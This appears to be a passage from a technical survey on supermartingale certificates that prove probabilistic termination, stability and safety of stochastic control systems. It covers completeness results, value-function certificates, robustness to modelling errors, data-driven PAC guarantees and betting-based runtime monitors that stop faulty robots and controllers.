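A certificate that gives each state one number, which must fall by a fixed ε, can't work for the fair walk. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) uses two functions instead. V is nonnegative and never rises on average before the system reaches the target. U takes whole-number values, measures the distance to the target, and is zero only there. For every level r, among the states with V ≤ r, U must have an upper bound B and must fall at the next step with at least some probability δ > 0.

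By Kushner's inequality, the probability that V ever exceeds r is at most V(x)/r. While V stays at or below r, B consecutive decreases in U bring the system to the target, and this happens in any B steps with probability at least δᴮ. So, with probability one, either the system reaches the target or V exceeds r. The probability of never reaching the target is therefore at most V(x)/r, and since r can be arbitrarily large, it is zero. For the fair walk, V and U can both be x, with δ = ½.

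The rule is complete if the states can be numbered s₁, s₂, s₃, … and each has finitely many possible successors. If the system reaches the target with probability one, the probability of ever getting beyond the n-th state tends to zero as n grows. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana choose numbers n₁ < n₂ < … such that, from each of the first k states, the probability of getting beyond state number n_k is at most 1/2ᵏ. They define V(s) as the sum over k of the probabilities of getting beyond n_k from s, which is finite because of how the n_k were chosen. V never rises on average, because each probability in the sum either equals its average after the next step or is already 1. A state beyond n_k has V ≥ k, so only finitely many states lie below any level of V, and U is bounded on them. The finiteness of these sets replaces the compactness used earlier.

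Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana say the result ended a roughly 40-year search for a complete rule. They also proved that an earlier rule by McIver and colleagues is complete, although its inventors had believed otherwise. The proof doesn't apply to disturbances drawn from a continuous distribution, which are standard in control.

Kura and Unno have a certificate that also covers continuous distributions. It assigns each state a probability distribution, rather than a single number, for the number of remaining visits to A before B. For the fair walk, this is an ordinary distribution with an infinite average. Every system that satisfies a Streett pair with probability one has such a certificate, but Kura and Unno know of no algorithm for finding one.

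### Absorbing regions

In May 2026, Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy showed how to extend a complete rule for reaching a target to all ω-regular properties. For persistence with probability one, their theorem says that the system settles in Xₛ exactly when Xₛ contains a suitable region J, which they call absorbing. (States from which the system may fail to settle can be left out if it never reaches them.) There are two conditions:

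- from every state in J, the system ever leaves Xₛ with probability at most some γ < 1, and
- from every state, the system reaches J with probability one.

The system can leave J and even Xₛ, so J need not be closed under the dynamics. Each time the system leaves Xₛ, it later returns to J and again has at least a 1 − γ chance of staying in Xₛ forever, so it leaves only finitely often. The 2023 stabilisation certificate lacked the first condition because it limited the probability of leaving during one excursion, not over the whole future.

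For the converse, let J be the set of states in Xₛ from which the probability of ever leaving Xₛ is at most ½. If a trajectory settles, then by a theorem of Lévy, the probability of a future visit outside Xₛ, given the current state, tends to zero. The trajectory must therefore eventually enter J. The argument works on any state space, compact or not.

In the casino, J can be the set of states where the gambler is in debt. If ε = 0.1, a gambler who owes one dollar gets out of debt with probability 0.9/1.1, or about 82%. Each debt therefore has about an 18% chance of being permanent, so the gambler falls into debt 5.5 times on average. The probability of getting out of debt is the certificate for the first condition. The rule of Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana applies to the second condition, with V and U both equal to the gambler's wealth plus one.

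A region of this kind also helps in the earlier example, where x becomes x² or 2x − x² and should settle within 0.05 of 0 or 1. No RSM exists for reaching an inescapable set inside this target. But x(1 − x) never rises on average, and it exceeds 0.0475 outside the target. Let J be the set of states where x(1 − x) is at most half that value, which are those within about 0.024 of 0 or 1. By Kushner's inequality, the probability of leaving the target from any state in J is at most ½. The system reaches the interior of J with probability one, the state space [0, 1] is compact and the dynamics are continuous, so the compactness argument provides a neural RSM for reaching J.

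The theorem also covers properties that hold with a probability p below one. For these properties, one adds a region I and proves a lower bound on the probability of staying in I forever, and this bound can be arbitrarily close to p.

Combining the decomposition with the complete rules for countable state spaces gives the first complete certificates for ω-regular properties that use only numbers. Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy leave completeness open for uncountable spaces, which still lack a complete rule for reaching a region with probability one. Compactness and continuity solve this problem in the special case above.

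### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already train a value function, which resembles a certificate. It gives the expected total reward from each state under a policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, the value function can be turned into a Streett supermartingale.

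Consider a target that is closed under the dynamics, with a reward of 1 at every step inside it. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). Let W(x) be the amount by which the value at x falls short of this. If the system needs exactly n steps from x, then

W(x) = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹.

W is thus a discounted count of the remaining steps. One step later the last term is gone, so W has fallen by γⁿ⁻¹.

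When the time is random and its average is at most H from every relevant state, the paper's general lemma guarantees a decrease of (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹. For γ = 0.99 and a true time of 100 steps, this is about 0.0037. W is about 63, so the bound on the average time is 63/0.0037, or about 17,000 steps. The lemma includes the factor 1 − γ because it also covers targets that the system may leave after collecting a single reward. A closed target doesn't need this factor, and the paper's worked example omits it. Without it, the decrease is 0.37 and the time bound is about 171 steps.

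The bound depends on γ even for a closed target. It improves to 105 steps with γ = 0.999, but is about 340,000 with γ = 0.9. Strong discounting makes W almost flat far from the target, so a grid check would also need a very fine mesh there.

The requirement of a common H excludes the fair walk. On a compact space with continuous dynamics, H exists whenever the system reaches the interior of the target from every start, since the average time is at most (N + 1)/(1 − q). A neural network still can't match W exactly. W is zero inside the target and at least 1 everywhere outside it, so it jumps at the boundary. The function V from the compactness argument avoids the jump, and it is a kind of value function too. Its equation

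V(x) = φ(x) + φ(x)·E[V(x′)]

describes the expected total cost if each state x costs φ(x) and discounts the future by the factor φ(x).

For a general Streett pair, the first reward design requires knowing from which states the system will never again visit A or B, which the paper calls generally unrealistic to compute. The second design needs only the sets A and B. It gives a penalty in A outside B and a reward in B, and discounts only at those states. The reward must outweigh the penalties accumulated between visits to B. For γ = 0.99 and an average of up to 100 visits to A before the next visit to B, the reward must be at least 176 times the penalty.

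Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a maze of 20 by 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight properties, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability one and one that doesn't. They calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations and checked the certificate conditions at every reachable state. The certificates were valid for all the good policies and failed for all the bad ones. They confirmed the probabilities independently with the model checker PRISM, and those for the bad policies ranged from 2% to 83%.

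These experiments involved no learned value functions and no continuous states. A trained network would only approximate the value function, and Abate and colleagues leave open how to repair a certificate that fails because of approximation errors.

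## 2025 to 2026: when the deployed system differs from the model

The certificates so far prove properties of a mathematical model. A verifier computes the expected decrease of V from the dynamics f and the noise distribution d that an engineer supplied, and Abate notes that this step uses full knowledge of the model. The disturbance ω accounts for randomness, but the proof does not account for errors in f or d.

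### Which step of the proof fails

The stability proof for a ranking supermartingale (RSM) requires that V fall by ε on average outside the stabilisation set, whatever happened earlier, and that the set be closed. Different modelling errors violate different conditions.

Friction or a worn motor changes f. Suppose the motor in the one-dimensional loop delivers only 40% of the intended action, so that x′ = 0.8x + 0.1ω. Outside [−0.4, 0.4], V(x) = |x| still falls by 0.2|x| on average, and the state still reaches the set. But the state can now move from 0.4 to 0.42, so the set is no longer closed under the dynamics. Runs of bad disturbances push the state out of the set infinitely often.

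If a delay makes the controller act on the previous reading, the loop becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁ + 0.1ωₜ. Started at 0.9 with no earlier reading, it stays at 0.9 on average in the first step, so V doesn't fall. It is certain to be in the set at step 3 but can leave it at step 4, reaching −0.475. The loop still settles, because the effect of the starting state shrinks by a factor of four every four steps and the disturbances alone can't push |x| above 1/3. A proof would need a certificate that depends on both the current and the previous reading, since the next state depends on both.

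Correlated noise can be worse. The robot from the first section slips backwards with probability 1/4 at each step. If the first draw repeats forever, the slip probability at each step is still 1/4, but a quarter of all robots move away from the target and never return. Heavier noise can raise the expected next value of V or, as Gaussian noise does in this loop, eventually push the system out of any bounded set. A sensor error e makes the policy choose π(x + e) instead of π(x), which changes the next state.

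Rounding affects both the verifier and the controller. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers check the wrong network, because they bound the one defined in exact arithmetic instead of the one that runs on a chip. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds a network's terms in a different order can therefore compute a slightly different policy.

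### How much error the spare margin absorbs

Some of these errors are harmless if they are small enough. Let η be the greatest distance between the real and the modelled next state, given the same state and the same disturbance. V can differ by at most L_V·η between the two, so outside the stabilisation set

E[V(real next state)] ≤ E[V(x′)] + L_V·η ≤ V(x) − (ε − L_V·η).

V therefore remains an RSM if η < ε/L_V, and the bound on the average time to reach the set rises from V(x)/ε to V(x)/(ε − L_V·η). An engineer who knows η in advance can add L_V·η to the margin τK in the grid check.

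The sets must also stay closed, which the inequality does not guarantee. In the one-dimensional loop, ε = 0.2 and L_V = 1, so the decrease tolerates any η below 0.2. But from a state in [−0.4, 0.4], the modelled loop can reach 0.3 in absolute value, which leaves room for an error of only 0.1. The policy halves sensor error, so a sensor error of up to 0.2 is acceptable. The eight-cell grid check proved only ε = 0.05, a looser bound that reduces the guaranteed tolerance to η < 0.05.

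An error in the noise distribution needs a different inequality. Let ρ be the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the real and assumed distributions. The expected next value of V then changes by at most ρ times the range of V. For the loop this range is 1, so V remains a valid certificate for any ρ below 0.2 if the disturbances stay within [−1, 1]. Reach-avoid certificates for higher probabilities can be more sensitive to this error because they must take larger values at the unsafe states. A certificate for 99.9999% has to rise to a million there, so if one step can lead to an unsafe state, moving a millionth of the probability can add about 1 to the expectation.

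All this requires a trustworthy η. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same Lipschitz inequality for a learned model of traffic, but its proof treats an average relative error as a bound at every state and substitutes the learned model's derivatives for the unknown true ones. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) is more careful and claims only tolerance to a bounded mismatch, with a guarantee "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself".

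In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) use data to estimate a function that bounds the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator at each state and action. They treat this gap as a disturbance and design the controller to withstand it. The result holds with high confidence for the simulator, but it does not cover the gap between the simulator and reality.

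If the engineer knows the form of the equations but not some constants, one certificate can cover a whole range of values. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) adds the unknown constants to the state, where they never change, and applies the usual certificates to the enlarged system. For the loop with motor strength κ anywhere between 0.5 and 1, V = |x| falls by at least 0.1 on average outside the set, and the set stays closed. The synthesised policies may depend on the constants, so whoever runs such a policy has to know the actual values.

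### What confidence replaces probability one

When the noise distribution is unknown, one can sample it. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) assume that f is known and continuous, and that the disturbances are independent and drawn from a known bounded set, every part of which has positive probability. They prove that a system can stay in a compact set forever with positive probability only if some part of that set is inescapable, like the cores in the 2023 section. Finding such a core requires knowing which disturbances are possible but not how likely they are, so this half of the problem needs no samples.

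The other half is reaching the core. For this they fit a function h that should grow by a factor γ > 1 at every step outside the core. Since h can't exceed some maximum H there, a system that starts where h is at least β can make at most

K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

such steps before it enters the core. The fitting procedure demands growth at all states, but only for M sampled disturbances. If h has m adjustable coefficients and

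M ≥ (2/r)·(ln(1/δ) + m),

then, with confidence 1 − δ, a fresh disturbance preserves the growth with probability at least 1 − r from every certified state. The system then reaches the core, and stays safe for ever, with probability at least (1 − r)ᴷ.

With 20 coefficients, K = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 6,800 samples are enough for r = 1%, which gives a probability of 82%. Raising that probability to 99% takes r = 0.05% and about 135,000 samples.

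The risk r concerns future disturbances, while δ is the chance that the data were misleading, in which case the conclusion may be false. If the state space is closed and h certifies every state in it, the system has at least a (1 − r)ᴷ chance of reaching the core in every block of K steps, so it eventually gets there. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the system settles with probability one.

This depends heavily on knowing the set of possible disturbances, because no finite sample can rule out a one-in-a-billion disturbance that would keep the system from ever settling.

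When f is also unknown, the guarantees are weaker. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes two such methods from 2025. Taheri and Zamani train both the controller and the certificate as neural networks, and Lavaei uses several recorded trajectories of a polynomial system. Both methods guarantee safety only for a finite time. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) fits a certificate to trajectories from randomly drawn starting states. Its probability measure covers the starting states as well as the disturbances, so a small region of bad starting states can remain, as with simulation.

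A bound that holds with 99% confidence at any one state chosen in advance may not hold at all states simultaneously, and the states a trajectory will visit are not known in advance. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) therefore replaces the pointwise guarantee with a uniform one. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports that an earlier method invalidated its guarantee by using the same samples at two nested levels of its argument, and draws fresh samples instead.

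Lipschitz constants are another weak point. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) estimates them from data for unknown dynamics, but the function could be steeper between the samples.

### Betting against a certificate

An engineer can also deploy the system and check whether the certificate's condition holds as it runs. Without noise, a single step on which V fails to fall refutes the condition. With noise, V often rises by chance, so a single rise is not enough. Giacobbe and colleagues instead test the condition by betting on the changes in V, with the bets designed so that the bettor can expect to profit only if the condition fails.

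After each step outside the stabilisation set, the monitor computes the excess of the observed change over the permitted one,

Dₙ = V(xₙ₊₁) − V(xₙ) + ε.

It divides Dₙ by a bound on the largest possible loss, fixed before the step, so that the resulting score Wₙ is never below −1. The bettor starts with wealth M₀ = 1 and, before seeing each score, chooses a stake λₙ between 0 and 1. Wealth then changes to

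Mₙ₊₁ = Mₙ·(1 + λₙWₙ).

If the expected decrease holds, the average score is at most zero given everything seen so far. No stake can then increase the expected wealth, so Mₙ is a nonnegative supermartingale. An alarm sounds when Mₙ reaches 1/δ.

Wealth starts at 1 and the alarm sounds when it reaches 1/δ, so Kushner's inequality, which statisticians call Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm over an infinite run to δ. With δ = 5%, the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20, and a valid certificate has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it, however the bettor chooses the stakes. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove that the probability of an alarm before the condition first fails is at most δ.

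The monitor sets its stakes, which affect detection, using past scores. It either weights all retained scores equally or gives more weight to recent scores or those from nearby states. It divides its capital among several such strategies and reserves some for later bets, so that losses during a long period of normal operation don't exhaust the capital.

If the average score is at least s at every step, scores never exceed 1 and a strategy with capital c keeps its stake at s/2, the alarm sounds within

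N ≥ (8/s²)·ln(1/(δ·c·γ))

steps with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is now the accepted chance of missing the violation. Halving the violation quadruples this number.

### The robot on the hill

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the monitor by putting a hill in the robot's way. Between 7 and 3 units from the target, the probability of slipping rises from 1/4 to

1/4 + a·(1 − |x − 5|/2),

which peaks at x = 5. The certificate is the distance x, and it has to fall by 0.005 per step on average. On the hill it changes on average by −0.005 + 0.02·a·(1 − |x − 5|/2), so the condition fails for every a above 0.

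When a is below 1/4, the robot makes progress on average everywhere. The distance remains an RSM with the smaller ε = 0.005 − 0.02a, so for a = 1/16 the bound on the average time rises only from 1,800 to 2,400 steps (using the distance minus 1 as V). When a is from 1/4 up to 3/4, the distance can no longer be used to prove arrival, but the robot still arrives with probability one. It always has some chance of stepping forwards, and beyond the hill it drifts back towards the target, so it gets infinitely many attempts at crossing.

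At a = 3/4 the robot always slips at x = 5 and never gets past it. But arrival with probability one loses its practical value well before a reaches 3/4. At a = 1/2 the robot drifts backwards throughout the stretch from x = 6 to x = 4, and crossing it takes more than 10⁴⁵ steps on average.

An alarm therefore shows that the proof no longer applies, not that the robot will fail. The robot may only take a third longer, or it may meet a hill it cannot cross.

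Dividing by 0.02 gives scores of 3/4 for a slip and −1/4 for a forward step. A bettor who stakes everything multiplies wealth by 1.75 after a slip and by 0.75 otherwise. With the modelled slip probability of 1/4, the average factor is exactly 1. At the steepest point with a = 1/4, half the steps are slips, and wealth typically reaches 20 after about 22 steps. With a = 1/16, even the best constant stake needs about 300 steps at the same point. The real monitor isn't given the slope and meets the gentle part first. In the hill experiments, its median delay after reaching the hill was 588 steps with equal weights and 441 with the best weighting by recency.

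The absence of an alarm from the monitor doesn't prove anything about states the system hasn't visited. As the robot moves from 10 to 7, which takes about 600 steps on average, it behaves exactly as modelled even if the hill ahead is impassable.

### What the monitor detected

In the control experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues could compute the true expected changes, so they knew when a violation occurred. They ran each setting 50 times with δ = 5%. The table shows the number of runs with an alarm and, where at least half the runs had one, the median delay in observations.

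| Change to the system | Steps in violation | Equal weights | Recent scores favoured | Nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
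| Linear controller, feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails at some temperatures but holds on average along the trajectory, so a betting test that pools all the scores does not detect the failure. Tracking the temperature at which each score was recorded solves this. With the linear controller whose feedback was 5% weaker, the condition failed at every step, yet most runs ended without an alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the condition holds, even at states the system has visited.

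The researchers also monitored 16 neural controller–certificate pairs from Badings and colleagues under slips, sensor errors, gusts and actuator bias. When they tested only whether the certificate did not rise on average, the monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%. These figures are hard to interpret because some alarms may reflect changes the researchers had made to the systems. They had slowed the dynamics and reduced the noise to get longer trajectories, and nobody had verified the certificates for the altered systems, even without the disturbances.

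### Stopping and repairing

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar monitor for safety certificates. The certificate is a nonnegative function B that is at least 1 outside the safe set and whose expected value never rises, so a system starting at x stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x). A bettor who always stakes 1/B(xₜ) has wealth B(xₜ)/B(x₀), so the certificate's value is already a valid but inflexible monitor. With valid certificates and a 5% limit on false alarms, this fixed bet raised false alarms in at most 4.8% of runs from any tested start, and the paper's adaptive bet did so in at most 0.9%.

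In one of their experiments, they added a disturbance from step 100 that made a certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but the system stayed in the safe set in all of them. In another system, whose certificate was invalid from the start, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

They also monitored a robot arm controlled by a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. With faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, the arm left its workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping the arm automatically at the alarm reduced this to 19 runs. Some exits came within 35 to 39 steps, too fast for the evidence to accumulate. The researchers used an alarm threshold that starts low and rises, which speeds up early alarms but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. No false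 alarms occurred in the fault-free runs.

The arm completed its task in only about 6% of the faulty runs, with or without the stop. After the researchers corrected the policy's actions using the recorded runs, 56% of runs completed the task and 0.6% left the workspace. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) had already used monitoring data to retrain policies and certificates for systems without noise.

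Retraining produces new networks that the old proof doesn't cover, and a monitor that raises no alarm is no substitute for a new proof. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) therefore repairs the certificate locally when a new obstacle appears after deployment, then verifies the repaired certificate once so that later runs can reuse it.
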